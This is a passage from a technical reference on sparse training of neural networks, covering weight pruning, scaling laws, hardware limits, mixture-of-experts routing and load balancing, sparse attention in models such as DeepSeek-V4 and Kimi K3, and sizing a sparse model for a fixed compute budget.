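| G | – | 0.1 | Leave out | – |
| H | – | 0.4 | Leave out | – |

B has the smallest weight, ignoring sign, so RigL drops it. F has the largest gradient among the connections not in use, so RigL adds it with a weight of zero. If the gradient stayed the same and the learning rate were 0.1, the next training step would raise this weight to 0.09. Choosing F requires the gradients of all eight connections, but RigL calculates all eight only once every 100 steps, so this adds little computation.

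Evci and colleagues tested the method on ResNet-50, an image network that reached 76.8% on ImageNet when dense. The FLOP figures below are shares of the dense network's training compute and assume that the chip skips every zero:

| Method | Accuracy, 80% zeros | Training FLOP | Accuracy, 90% zeros | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed random zeros | 70.6% | 0.23 | 65.8% | 0.10 |
| Smaller dense network | 72.1% | 0.20 | 68.9% | 0.12 |
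| Sparse evolutionary training | 72.9% | 0.23 | 69.6% | 0.10 |
| RigL | 74.6% | 0.23 | 72.0% | 0.10 |
| Gradual pruning | 75.6% | 0.56 | 73.9% | 0.51 |
| RigL, five times as many steps | 76.6% | 1.14 | 75.7% | 0.52 |

RigL clearly beat a smaller dense network with similar compute. With 90% zeros and five times as many steps, it also beat gradual pruning with about the same FLOP. But it did not match the full dense network with less compute. The longer run with 80% zeros came within 0.2 points and took 14% more FLOP. The table doesn't include a full-size dense network trained for half as long, which would have been the natural comparison for the run that scored 75.7%.

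### What zeros are worth in a language model

Frantar and colleagues trained 48 versions of T5, a language model design from Google, and 112 image networks, with up to 87.5% zeros. The same kind of scaling law fitted both:

**loss = (a × (1 − S)ᵇ + c) × N⁻ⁿ + (d ÷ D)ᵐ + e**

N is the number of non-zero weights, D is the amount of training data, and S is the share of weights that are zero. The lowercase letters are fitted constants. S appears only in the term for network size, so a given share of zeros has the same effect as multiplying the number of weights by a fixed factor, whatever the amount of data.

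For T5 with 75% zeros, that factor is 2.16. A sparse network with 100 million non-zero weights does as well as a dense one with 216 million, given the same data. But the sparse network began training with 400 million weights, and the FLOP spent before it reached its final size count towards the bill. Combining the factors with the cost formula shows whether sparsity saves any training compute:

| Final share of zeros | Size of the equally good dense network | Training FLOP, sparse | Training FLOP, equally good dense | Sparse ÷ dense |
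|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.59 | 1.38 | 1.59 | 0.86 |
| 75% | 2.16 | 2.13 | 2.16 | 0.98 |
| 87.5% | 2.63 | 3.63 | 2.63 | 1.38 |

All the figures except those in the last column are multiples of the values for a dense network with N weights. On a chip that skips every zero, gradual pruning saves 14% of the training FLOP at 50% zeros and almost nothing at 75%. At 87.5%, it uses 38% more. Sun and colleagues had hoped for 90 to 99%.

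Jin, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *The Journey Matters*, reached a similar conclusion in a simpler way. They pruned language models that started with 58 to 468 million parameters during training, and found that the average number of active parameters over the run predicted the final loss. A dense network of that average size, trained on the same number of tokens, did equally well. Since training FLOP also depend on the average, the sparse and dense runs used the same amount of compute.

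The benefit comes after training. When 80% of the weights were zero at the end, the sparse network averaged about 40% of its starting size during training, the same size as the equally good dense network, but finished at 20%, half the size of the dense one. Jin and colleagues saved no compute in practice, because their software still multiplied by the zeros. An experiment with 80% zeros could take up to five times the FLOP they counted.

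Both teams mostly trained on fresh text. Frantar and colleagues thought sparsity might be more useful where data is limited and developers have to repeat it. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Data Is Scarce*, tested this with 500 training runs on up to 2.6 billion different tokens, repeated for as many as 16 passes. Their networks were sparse throughout, with connections that dropped out and regrew at random. They estimated how much fresh text the repeated text was worth:

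**effective tokens = U × (1 + Q × (1 − exp(−R ÷ Q)))**

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and Q measures how slowly repeated text loses its value. Q was 4.4 for dense networks and about 6.9 for networks with half their weights set to zero. Sixteen passes over the same text were therefore worth one pass over 5.3 times as much fresh text for a dense network, and 7.1 times as much for a sparse one.

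From their fitted law, Wu and colleagues calculated that a network with about 60% zeros could match the best dense network with an eighth of the training FLOP, given 1.3 billion different tokens. The sparse network would have 0.68 billion active weights and the dense one 2.6 billion. This is the strongest recent result in favour of removing weights, but the comparison favours the sparse network, because the dense one is trained to the lowest loss possible with unlimited compute, and the last small improvements in loss take a lot of compute. The one-eighth figure also assumes a chip that skips every zero. If the chip did all the multiplications, the sparse run would need 2.5 times as many FLOP, or about a third of the dense run's. Wu and colleagues estimate an eight- to tenfold reduction for up to 130 billion different tokens, but that is 50 times as much text as they tested.

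### Why 90% zeros does not make a chip ten times faster

A network with 90% of its weights set to zero needs a tenth of the multiplications, but a GPU or TPU usually takes much more than a tenth of the time to do them. One reason is that the chip has to store the position of each remaining weight. If a weight and its position each take 16 bits, a matrix with half its weights removed takes as much memory as before. With 90% removed, it takes a fifth of the memory instead of a tenth.

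The chip also has to fetch the input that belongs to each remaining weight, and these inputs are scattered across memory. Chips read memory fastest in long unbroken stretches, so the processor does no useful arithmetic while it waits for the scattered data.

The width of the matrix units causes the greatest difficulty. Sun and colleagues describe how a Tensor Core, the matrix unit in Nvidia's GPUs, multiplied 4 × 4 blocks of numbers at a time, while Google's TPU used a 128 × 128 grid. Such a unit can skip a block only if every weight in it is zero. If 90% of the weights are zero, at random positions, a 4 × 4 block has a 0.9¹⁶, or 18.5%, chance of being all zeros, so skipping these blocks would make the multiplication at most 1.23 times as fast. A 128 × 128 block would almost never be all zeros.

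Programs written for sparse matrices can do better. In *Sparse GPU Kernels for Deep Learning*, Gale, Zaharia and colleagues (2020) made sparse versions of a language network and an image network run 1.2 to 2.1 times as fast as the dense ones on Nvidia's V100. Their programs reached 27% of the chip's peak speed for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. But networks with irregular zeros cannot use Tensor Cores, which dense networks rely on for most of their speed. In *The Sparsity Roofline* (2023), small image networks could be sped up only about 1.5-fold before they lost accuracy. A network with 87.5% zeros needs an eighth of the FLOP, but it could not run eight times as fast.

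Removing whole rows or columns avoids these problems, because it leaves a smaller dense matrix that any chip handles well. But developers then have less choice about which weights to remove, so accuracy starts to fall after a smaller share of them is gone. Mixtures of experts take the idea further by skipping whole blocks of the network.

### Two zeros in every four

Nvidia's GPUs since the A100 of 2020 have supported a pattern called 2:4, in which two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. It is a compromise between zeroing weights irregularly and removing whole rows. The chip stores only the other two weights and their positions within the group, and its peak speed doubles, according to *Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks* (Mishra, Latorre and colleagues, 2021). *SpenseGPT* (2026) reports that some chips from AMD and Meta now support the pattern too, but its tests on Nvidia's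 B200 show that small 2:4 multiplications can run slower than dense ones.

The 2:4 rule reduces accuracy only slightly. Frantar and colleagues found that 2:4 zeros made a network equivalent to a dense one 1.56 times its size, compared with 1.59 for irregular zeros. Keeping only one weight in four raised the multiple to just 1.62, compared with 2.16 for irregular zeros, so a stricter rule adds little benefit.

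Using the pattern in training is harder than using it in a finished model. The backward pass uses the same weights with rows and columns swapped, so the zeros have to fit the pattern in both directions. The backward pass also includes a multiplication that involves no weights, and speeding that up means setting half the gradients to zero.

In *Accelerating Transformer Pre-training with 2:4 Sparsity*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) solved these problems for the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and hold most of a language model's weights. On one RTX 3090, a gaming GPU, one of these layers trained up to 1.7 times as fast. Whole GPT-2 models trained only 1.18 to 1.21 times as fast, because the rest of the network stayed dense.

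The sparse models did about as well as the dense ones on language tests, but they predicted text less well. With 774 million parameters, the sparse model's loss was 2.564, 2.8% higher than the dense model's 2.493. Under Kaplan and colleagues' rule that loss is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power 0.05, cutting a dense run's compute by about 43% would raise its loss by the same amount. By this rough measure, a 1.21-fold speed-up does not make up for the worse loss.

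In *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond* (2026), Madhyastha, Haziza and colleagues at Meta later avoided most of the loss penalty by mixing sparse and dense training steps. They measured 2:4 multiplications at about 1.5 times the dense speed, and calculated that using them throughout the feed-forward layers would make training a 405-billion-parameter model 1.2 times as fast. They added a second method that skips activations, the numbers passed between layers, and estimated a total speed-up of 1.35 times for a 1-billion-parameter model and 1.39 times for a 7-billion-parameter model.

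Madhyastha and colleagues did not time whole runs, and the estimate for the larger model cannot be right. Only 10,000 of that model's 48,000 training steps were sparse. If each of those ran 2.2 times as fast, as they calculate, the whole run would be 1.13 times as fast. Even if the sparse steps took no time, the whole run would be only 1.26 times as fast.

### Chips built for irregular zeros

Sun and colleagues called for new hardware that could train sparse networks directly. Cerebras sells the best-known hardware of this kind. Its chips keep memory close to the processing units, so they can fetch scattered data quickly, and they start a multiplication only when a non-zero number arrives.

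*Sparse-IFT* reports timings of GPT-3 training on the Cerebras CS-2. The researchers widened the network as they added zeros to keep the FLOP constant, so an ideal chip would have taken the same time at every level of sparsity. The CS-2 came close to this at up to 75% zeros. At 90%, training took 2.82 times as long as for the dense network, compared with about ten times as long when the chip did not skip the zeros. Skipping the zeros therefore made training the 90% sparse network about 3.5 times as fast, which is well short of tenfold but more than GPUs have achieved with irregular zeros.

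Agarwalla and colleagues report speeds close to the theoretical limit on the newer CS-3, but only for a single large matrix multiplication. Shah (2026), in *Exploring Sparse Matrix Multiplication Kernels on the Cerebras CS-3*, found that the machine did one kind of sparse multiplication up to 20 times as fast as an ordinary processor at 90% zeros, but that the advantage shrank or disappeared above 99%. These tests compare Cerebras machines with a theoretical limit, with themselves or with an ordinary processor. They don't show how much it would cost to reach the same loss on rented GPUs, which a developer choosing how to train a model would need to know.

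## Running only part of a network: mixtures of experts and sparse attention

A mixture of experts avoids the trouble GPUs have with scattered zeros, because each expert is a small dense network that the GPU either runs in full or skips. Sparse attention similarly skips some of the comparisons between tokens.

### One token through a layer of experts

Most language models alternate attention layers with feed-forward layers. In a mixture of experts, developers replace most of the feed-forward layers, each with a router and a pool of smaller feed-forward networks called experts. The name can mislead, because nobody assigns an expert a subject. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, a newsletter article by codepointer, explains that all the experts train together with the rest of the network and that each layer has its own pool. Kimi K3 has 92 layers with their own pools.

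A token reaches the layer as a list of numbers, x. The router multiplies this list by a small table of weights to get one score, h, for each expert. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, give the usual way to turn the scores of n experts into an output:

**pᵢ = exp(hᵢ) ÷ (exp(h₁) + … + exp(hₙ))**

**output = sum of pᵢ × Eᵢ(x) over the k experts with the highest scores**

Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i. The layer never calculates the outputs of the other experts, which is where the saving comes from. Take a layer with four experts that uses two for each token, and suppose for simplicity that each expert's output is a single number:

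| Expert | Score h | exp(h) | Weight p | Chosen? | Expert's output | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.24 | Yes | −1.0 | −0.24 |
| B | −1.0 | 0.37 | 0.03 | No | – | – |
| C | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.64 | Yes | 3.0 | 1.93 |
| D | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | No | – | – |

The layer's output is 1.93 − 0.24 = 1.69. The layer doesn't run B or D, so it does half the computation of one that runs all four.

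The weights p also let the router learn. Choosing the top two is a yes-or-no decision with no gradient, but the output changes smoothly with each weight. If a larger contribution from C would have reduced the error, the backward pass adjusts the router to give C a higher weight for similar tokens.

Routing takes little compute. In Kimi K2, each layer's router has 7,168 × 384 weights, or 2.8 million, while a single expert has 44 million. Each layer of Kimi K2 also has one shared expert, which processes every token, and Kimi K3 has two per layer. codepointer explains that the shared experts tend to learn operations useful for nearly all tokens, so the other experts don't each have to learn them.

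### When a few experts get most of the tokens

Early in training, the router may by chance send more tokens to some experts. These experts then learn faster, so the router sends them even more. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues measured this effect in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), using a language model with 256 experts. Without any correction, the busiest expert received 17.8 times the average number of tokens, and the model's perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) was 39.8. With a correction, the busiest expert received at most 1.5 times the average, and perplexity fell to about 35.6.

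Uneven use of the experts wastes parameters. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) notes that rarely used experts get too little gradient to learn from. Uneven use also wastes time, because developers spread the experts over many chips and a layer finishes only when its busiest chip does.

Some systems limit how many tokens an expert accepts. In the Switch Transformer, which sends each token to a single expert, the limit is

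**capacity = tokens in the batch ÷ number of experts × capacity factor**

With 800 tokens, four experts and a capacity factor of 1.25, each expert has room for 250 tokens. If the router sends 400 tokens to expert C, 150 of them skip the layer and continue unchanged to the next one. A higher capacity factor would make room for these tokens but waste memory and computing time on empty slots. Fedus and colleagues also trained the router to spread tokens across the experts, so typically less than 1% of tokens skipped the layer.

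They did so with an auxiliary loss, an extra term that training tries to reduce along with the prediction error:

**auxiliary loss = α × n × (f₁ × P₁ + … + fₙ × Pₙ)**

Here f is the share of tokens an expert receives, P is the average weight the router gives it, and α sets the strength of the correction. With four equally busy experts, every f and P is 0.25 and the term equals α. If C receives 70% of the tokens with an average weight of 0.55, and the others each receive 10% with an average weight of 0.15, the term rises to 1.72 × α. Because f is a count and has no gradient, training can reduce the term only by changing the router's weights, so it lowers them for crowded experts. Fedus and colleagues tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.00001 and settled on 0.01.

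The auxiliary loss can conflict with the main task. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that a model may predict text better if some experts handle more tokens than others, while the hardware works best with equal loads. A strong auxiliary loss pushes the router towards equal loads even where this makes the predictions worse.

### Adjusting the choice without an extra loss

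*Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) proposed adding a bias to each expert's score when the router chooses experts, but not when it weights their outputs. After each training step, the method lowers the biases of overloaded experts and raises those of underloaded ones. In models with up to 3 billion parameters, the method gave more even loads and better predictions than an auxiliary loss.

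DeepSeek used the method for DeepSeek-V3 and its successor. The bias changes by 0.001 per step, according to the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). DeepSeek also kept a very weak auxiliary loss, with a strength of 0.0001, to prevent extreme imbalance within a single passage.

The size of the change is hard to choose. codepointer explains that a fixed change does not account for how far an expert is from its proper load. With hundreds of experts, large changes make the loads swing back and forth, while small changes take too long to correct the loads.

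Kimi K3 uses quantile balancing, which calculates the bias directly from one batch:

1. For each token, find the highest adjusted score that just missed selection. This is the token's cutoff.
2. For each expert, subtract the cutoff from the expert's unadjusted score, for every token in the batch.
3. Set the expert's bias so that the right share of these differences ends up above zero. In Kimi K3 the share is 16 out of 896, or 1.8%.
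4. Use the new biases in the next training step.

Suppose a layer with four experts sends each of eight tokens to one expert, so each expert should get two tokens. Expert D gets none, and its scores for the eight tokens fall short of the cutoffs by 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9, 1.1, 1.5 and 2.0. Adding a bias of 0.4 to D's scores lifts exactly two of them above their cutoffs. At 0.001 per step, the bias would take 400 steps to reach 0.4. The biases of crowded experts fall at the same time, which also helps D win tokens. The next batch contains different tokens, so the loads will be only roughly equal.

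A large training run spreads the batch over many chips, and collecting every difference in one place would be slow. Kimi K3's developers instead had each chip count how many differences fell into each of a few hundred ranges, then added up the counts. Neitemeier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts*, found an efficient way to calculate the exact value. Compared with a cruder version that averages the chips' separate results, their method reduced the busiest expert's excess over the average load from 92% to 74% in a model with 7.5 billion parameters. They did not test it against Kimi K3's counts.

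Those percentages cover a whole training step. Within the smaller groups of tokens that chips process together, the busiest expert still had more than six times the average load. A single bias per expert cannot correct this, because each group contains different text. When Neitemeier and colleagues added a local correction to the router's gradients, the busiest expert's load fell to about 4.5 times the average. They ran each test only once and did not measure the effect on training speed. Kimi describes a separate method for spreading the work evenly over the chips.

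Routing can also make training unstable. During DeepSeek-V4's training, the loss sometimes jumped, and the developers traced the jumps to extreme values in the expert layers, which routing seemed to make worse. Returning to an earlier saved version of the model helped only for a while. Updating the router out of step with the rest of the network worked better, though the developers could not fully explain why.

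### What early models saved, and compared with what

Shazeer and colleagues measured large reductions in computation from experts three years before Sun and colleagues hoped for them from zero weights. They placed a layer of experts between two layers of an LSTM, a kind of network common in language modelling before the current designs. The dense baseline was the best published LSTM, with 151 million parameters excluding its word tables and output layer. A mixture of experts with 4.3 billion parameters used only 6% as much arithmetic per word and, after the same number of passes over the text, achieved a slightly better perplexity of 34.1, against 34.7 for the baseline.

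The saving in chip time was smaller. The mixture trained for 15 hours on 16 GPUs and the LSTM for 59 hours on 32 GPUs of the same type, so the mixture used 13% as many GPU-hours. Each GPU performed fewer FLOP per second on the mixture, and the 6% figure leaves out the output layer.

Adding experts helped only up to a point. In a test on 100 billion words, Shazeer and colleagues increased the number of experts while keeping the arithmetic per word roughly constant. Perplexity fell until there were 65,536 experts, when it was 39% lower than that of a dense network with equal arithmetic, but it rose again with 131,072 experts.

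In 2021, Fedus and colleagues made the Switch Transformer by replacing half the feed-forward layers of T5-Base, a dense 223-million-parameter model, with pools of 64 experts. It is best known for reaching T5-Base's quality in a seventh of the training time, while using the same number of FLOP per token.

That comparison overstates the benefit of experts, because T5-Base was small for the amount of compute it received. A developer not using experts could have spent the same compute on a larger dense model. Fedus and colleagues therefore also compared their model with T5-Large, which uses 3.5 times the FLOP per token. The sparse model was still faster, but only by a factor of 2.5. They then trained models with up to a trillion parameters and reported that these learned four times as fast as T5-XXL, the largest dense model in the T5 family.

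The largest model in *GLaM* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2021) had 1.2 trillion parameters, about seven times as many as GPT-3, and did better than GPT-3 on average across 29 language tasks. It needed half the FLOP to process a token and a third of the energy to train. Halving the FLOP per token cannot by itself cut energy use to a third, so other differences, such as the chips or the amount of training text, must also have helped.

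| Sparse model | Dense baseline | FLOP per token, sparse ÷ dense | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shazeer and colleagues, 4.3 billion parameters | Best published LSTM | 0.06 | 87% fewer GPU-hours |
| Switch Transformer, 64 experts | T5-Base | 1 | 7 times as fast |
| Switch Transformer, 64 experts | T5-Large | 0.29 | 2.5 times as fast |
| GLaM, 1.2 trillion parameters | GPT-3 | 0.5 | 67% less energy |

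The table lists different kinds of savings. Only the two Switch results come from tests that one laboratory ran on the same text and chips, so they are the best guide to how much the experts themselves contribute.

### The models of 2025 and 2026

Later models have many more parameters and use a smaller share of them. The last column applies the rule C ≈ 6 × N × D to the active parameters and pretraining tokens:

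| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Share active | Experts used in each layer | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% | 8 of 256 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 3.1% | 8 of 384 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% | 6 of 256 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% | 6 of 384 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
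| Kimi K3 | 2.78 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% | 16 of 896 | – |

*Kimi K2* presents its design as a variation on DeepSeek-V3's, with 50% more experts and a smaller attention component. Kimi K3 has even more experts, with 896 in each layer. To make so many practical, its developers halved the length of the list of numbers that each expert receives and returns, from 7,168 to 3,584. This makes each expert smaller and reduces the data that chips must send to one another.

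Kimi K3 uses a smaller share of its experts than Kimi K2 but a larger share of its parameters, which follows from the models' published dimensions. A Kimi K2 expert has three matrices of 7,168 × 2,048 numbers, or 44 million parameters in total, and a token uses eight experts in each of 60 layers. A Kimi K3 expert has three matrices of 3,584 × 3,072 numbers, or 33 million parameters in total, and a token uses 16 experts in each of 92 layers.

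| Parameters that one token uses | Kimi K2 | Share of total | Kimi K3 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the experts the router picks | 21.1 billion | 2.0% | 48.6 billion | 1.7% |
| In parts that process every token | 11.5 billion | 1.1% | 55.6 billion | 2.0% |
| All active parameters | 32.6 billion | 3.1% | 104.2 billion | 3.7% |

Kimi K3 uses a smaller fraction of its experts for each token than Kimi K2 does, but a larger fraction of its parameters. This is because the parts that process every token, including attention and the shared experts, grew nearly fivefold from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3, while the whole model grew less than threefold.

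The developers say that Kimi K3 has about 2.5 times the "scaling efficiency" of Kimi K2. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* explains this as the improvement in the model for a given amount of compute. Kimi K2 is also sparse, so the figure doesn't measure K3's advantage over a dense model. The developers also attribute the gain to a combination of a new form of attention, new connections between layers, the larger pool of experts, and better data and training methods, so it is unclear how much of it comes from sparsity.

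Although Kimi K3 is more efficient than Kimi K2, it has 3.2 times as many active parameters, so training it on the same text would take about 3.2 times the FLOP.

### Why 33 times fewer FLOP is not a 33-fold saving

DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, so training took about 6 × (4.9 × 10¹⁰) × (3.3 × 10¹³) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A dense network with 1.6 trillion parameters would take 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train on the same tokens, or 33 times as much. Like Kimi K2's 31-fold ratio, this one overstates the saving, because a much smaller dense model could match V4-Pro.

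A parameter in an expert contributes less than one in a dense network because it is used in fewer predictions and trained on less text. V4-Pro uses 6 of 384 experts for each token, so the average expert trained on about 520 billion of the 33 trillion tokens. In a dense network, every parameter would have trained on all of them.

The Switch Transformer shows how large the difference can be. A version with 128 experts had 7.4 billion parameters, 33 times as many as T5-Base, while using the same FLOP per token. Its ratio of stored parameters to those of an equal-compute dense network was therefore about the same as V4-Pro's ratio of total to active parameters. The models compare as follows after 100,000 training steps:

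| Model | Parameters | FLOP per token | Loss | Examples per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base, dense | 223 million | 1 | 1.731 | 1,600 |
| Switch, 128 experts | 7.4 billion | 1 | 1.561 | 1,000 |
| T5-Large, dense | 739 million | 3.5 | 1.550 | 470 |

The sparse model did almost as well as a dense model with a tenth of its parameters. Its real saving in FLOP was therefore about 3.5-fold, not 33-fold. The saving in time was smaller still, because the sparse model ran more slowly than T5-Base despite doing the same amount of arithmetic. It reached a loss of 1.50 in 63 hours, compared with 131 for T5-Large, a 2.1-fold saving.

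If the same ratio held for V4-Pro, a dense model with about 170 billion parameters would match it and take about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. This is only an illustration, because V4-Pro has experts in every layer and trained on far more text, so its true ratio could be higher or lower.

A recent comparison suggests that experts can do better than this. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a different family of open models, despite the similar name. One is a sparse model with 36 billion total and 4 billion active parameters. It scores within a few points of the same team's dense 32-billion-parameter model on every test, with about a seventh of the active parameters. The dense model is slightly better, so a fairer match would be a somewhat smaller dense model, and the saving per token is less than sevenfold. That is still a large part of the ninefold ratio between the sparse model's total and active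 parameters. But test scores also depend on training after pretraining, which can narrow the gap between two models, so this comparison is less direct than comparing loss at equal data.

DeepSeek's own results suggest that extra parameters are most useful for remembering facts. The model card reports scores for the models before they were trained to follow instructions. V4-Pro correctly answered 55% of the questions in a test of factual knowledge, while V4-Flash answered 30%. On a set of difficult reasoning problems, they scored 87.5% and 86.9%. V4-Pro also has nearly four times as many active parameters as V4-Flash, so its idle parameters may not account for all of the difference. Total size is clearly not the only factor, because the older DeepSeek-V3.2 has more than twice V4-Flash's total parameters but answered only 28% of the factual questions.

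### Attending to fewer tokens

Mixtures of experts do not reduce the number of comparisons between tokens in attention. In standard attention, each token is compared with every token before it, so a text of n tokens requires about n²/2 comparisons. A text of 10,000 tokens needs 50 million comparisons in each attention unit, and one of a million tokens needs 500 billion. The model also has to keep data about every earlier token in memory, in the key-value cache.

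Sparse attention has to find the useful earlier tokens without examining them all at full cost. DeepSeek-V4 does it in four steps:

1. It merges the data for every four neighbouring tokens into one entry.
2. A small component called the indexer compares the current token with each entry, using shorter lists of numbers and 4-bit arithmetic.
3. The indexer keeps the entries with the highest scores, up to 1,024 of them in V4-Pro.
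4. Full attention compares the current token with those entries and with the 128 most recent tokens, which it keeps unmerged.

At the millionth token there are 250,000 entries, and the full attention step makes 1,152 comparisons instead of a million. These layers alternate with layers that merge every 128 tokens into one entry and compare the current token with all of the merged entries and the recent tokens. At the millionth token, there are about 7,800 merged entries.

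Compute still grows with the square of the text's length, because the indexer scores every entry for every new token. Going by V4-Pro's published dimensions, each score takes only about 16,000 FLOP. But with 250,000 entries and about 30 such layers, choosing what to attend to takes about 1.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP for the millionth token, more than the 9.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP for the forward pass through the 49 billion active parameters.

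DeepSeek reports that, with a context of a million tokens, V4-Pro uses 27% of the FLOP that V3.2 does to generate one token, and 10% of the memory for the key-value cache. For V4-Flash, the figures are 10% and 7%. V3.2 already selected which tokens to attend to, so the improvement comes from merging tokens and other refinements to sparse attention. The saving over full attention would be larger. But for short texts, V4-Pro may need more compute than V3.2, because it has a third more active parameters.

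Kimi K3 reduces the computation in attention differently. In 69 of its 93 layers, each attention unit summarises all earlier tokens in a table of fixed size, which it updates as each token arrives, so the computation per token stays constant however long the text is. An exact word from far back can't be reliably recovered from this table, so the other 24 layers keep full attention. The computation in those layers still grows with the square of the text's length, but they make up only about a quarter of the network.

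### Savings in training and savings in use

Experts reduce arithmetic by the same factor in training and in use, because both the forward and backward passes skip the idle experts. They do not reduce the memory needed to store the model. At 4 bits per parameter, which its developers list as the standard format for using the model, Kimi K3 takes up about 1.4 trillion bytes, more than the combined memory of 17 H100s. A dense model with the same number of active parameters would fit on one H100. The developers recommend running Kimi K3 on systems with at least 64 accelerators.

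Serving many users at once also reduces the benefit. V4-Pro needs the weights of only 6 of the 384 experts in a layer to generate one token. If a system generates 100 tokens together and the experts for each are selected at random, it needs about 79% of the experts (1 − (378/384)¹⁰⁰). It still skips most of the arithmetic for each token, but it has to read most of the experts' weights from memory.

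When experts are on different chips, each token's data also has to travel to the chips that hold its experts, and the results have to travel back. DeepSeek found that this takes less time than the experts' arithmetic, so a well-written program can transfer data while the experts compute. For V4-Pro, a connection that carries a billion bytes per second can keep up with about 6 trillion FLOP per second, so a chip performing 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would need a connection of about 160 billion bytes per second. DeepSeek's program for doing this made ordinary use 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as a version that did the two steps in turn.

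One way to avoid the large amount of memory needed to run a sparse model is to train a small dense model to imitate it. Fedus and colleagues trained a dense model of 223 million parameters to imitate a sparse one of 3.8 billion. The dense model kept 29% of the sparse model's advantage over a dense model trained in the ordinary way.

Sparse attention saves the most compute when a finished model works on long texts. Pretraining usually begins with short passages, where attention takes little compute. In a dense network as wide as V4-Pro, with standard proportions, full attention would add about 7% to the FLOP used by the rest of the network for passages of 4,096 tokens, but at a million tokens it would multiply the total by about 19.

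DeepSeek therefore started V4's training with 4,000-token passages and full attention. It switched to sparse attention when the passages reached 64,000 tokens, after a short stage to train the indexer, and later lengthened the passages to a million tokens. V4-Flash trained on its first trillion tokens with full attention, and V4-Pro used full attention for longer. The 27% figure applies to a single token at the end of a million-token text, so it cannot be used to estimate the saving over a whole training run.

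Making a model cheaper to run can still reduce the cost of training it, because during reinforcement learning the model generates many attempts at problems, often thousands of tokens long. Cheaper attention lowers the cost of generating these attempts, as it does when the model serves customers. DeepSeek's overlapping program also gave its largest speed-ups, up to 1.96 times, in tasks such as generating attempts, where the chips often have only a few tokens to process at once.

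## Choosing how sparse a model to train on a fixed budget

The developer of a mixture-of-experts model has to decide how many experts to include and how many each token should use. Adding experts usually lowers the loss without adding FLOP. But the extra experts take up memory and slow the chips down, so the best number depends on the hardware as well as the model.

### From chips and days to a design

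A training budget usually starts as a number of chips for a number of days. Turning it into a design takes four steps:

1. Convert the chips and days into usable FLOP, C, with the hardware formula and an expected utilisation.
2. Choose the active parameters N and the tokens D so that 6 × N × D = C. Then choose the total parameters, which do not appear in the formula.
3. Check that the model fits in the chips' memory, and estimate how long the chips will wait for data from one another.
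4. Estimate the utilisation of this particular design. If it differs from the first guess, go back to step 1.

*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026), a study from Amazon, uses the example of four machines with eight B200s each, running for five days (432,000 seconds). A B200 has a 16-bit peak speed of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so the 32 chips could perform at most 32 × 432,000 × (2.25 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3.1 × 10²² FLOP. At 10.6% utilisation, the usable budget is 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, enough to train a model with 4 billion active parameters on 137 billion tokens, or one with 2 billion on 275 billion. Either model could have 10 billion or 200 billion total parameters for the same FLOP.

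### A scaling law with sparsity in it

Choosing the total requires a formula that predicts the loss from all of these quantities. Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, a study from Apple, proposed one by adding two sparsity terms to the usual scaling law for dense models. Sarkar and colleagues added the size of the experts and fitted the result to about 150 training runs:

**loss = 8.462 ÷ T⁰·¹⁰⁴⁸ + 88.32 ÷ D⁰·²⁰⁷ + 0.1828 ÷ A⁰·¹²⁴⁹ + 0.7123 ÷ (A⁰·⁵⁵⁶⁷ × T⁰·¹⁷⁰² × G⁰·⁹⁵¹³) + 0.3129**

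T is the total number of parameters, D the number of tokens, and A the share of parameters active for one token. G measures how finely the developer has divided the experts, and equals the width of an ordinary feed-forward layer divided by the width of one expert. If G is 4, each expert is a quarter as wide as an ordinary layer.

The first term is the loss from having too few parameters, and it falls as the model grows, even if the new parameters are mostly inactive. The second is the loss from having too little text. The third is a penalty for using a small share of the parameters, and it stays the same regardless of model size. The fourth is a further penalty for sparsity that shrinks when the model is larger or the experts are finer. The last is a constant that training cannot remove.

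Take the small model from the start of this reference, with 1 billion active parameters and 20 billion tokens. It needs 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP whatever its total size. With G at 4, the formula gives:

| Total parameters | Share active | Size term | Data term | Both sparsity terms | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 50% | 0.897 | 0.651 | 0.207 | 2.068 |
| 5 billion | 20% | 0.815 | 0.651 | 0.234 | 2.013 |
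| 10 billion | 10% | 0.758 | 0.651 | 0.257 | 1.979 |
| 20 billion | 5% | 0.705 | 0.651 | 0.284 | 1.952 |
| 40 billion | 2.5% | 0.655 | 0.651 | 0.313 | 1.932 |

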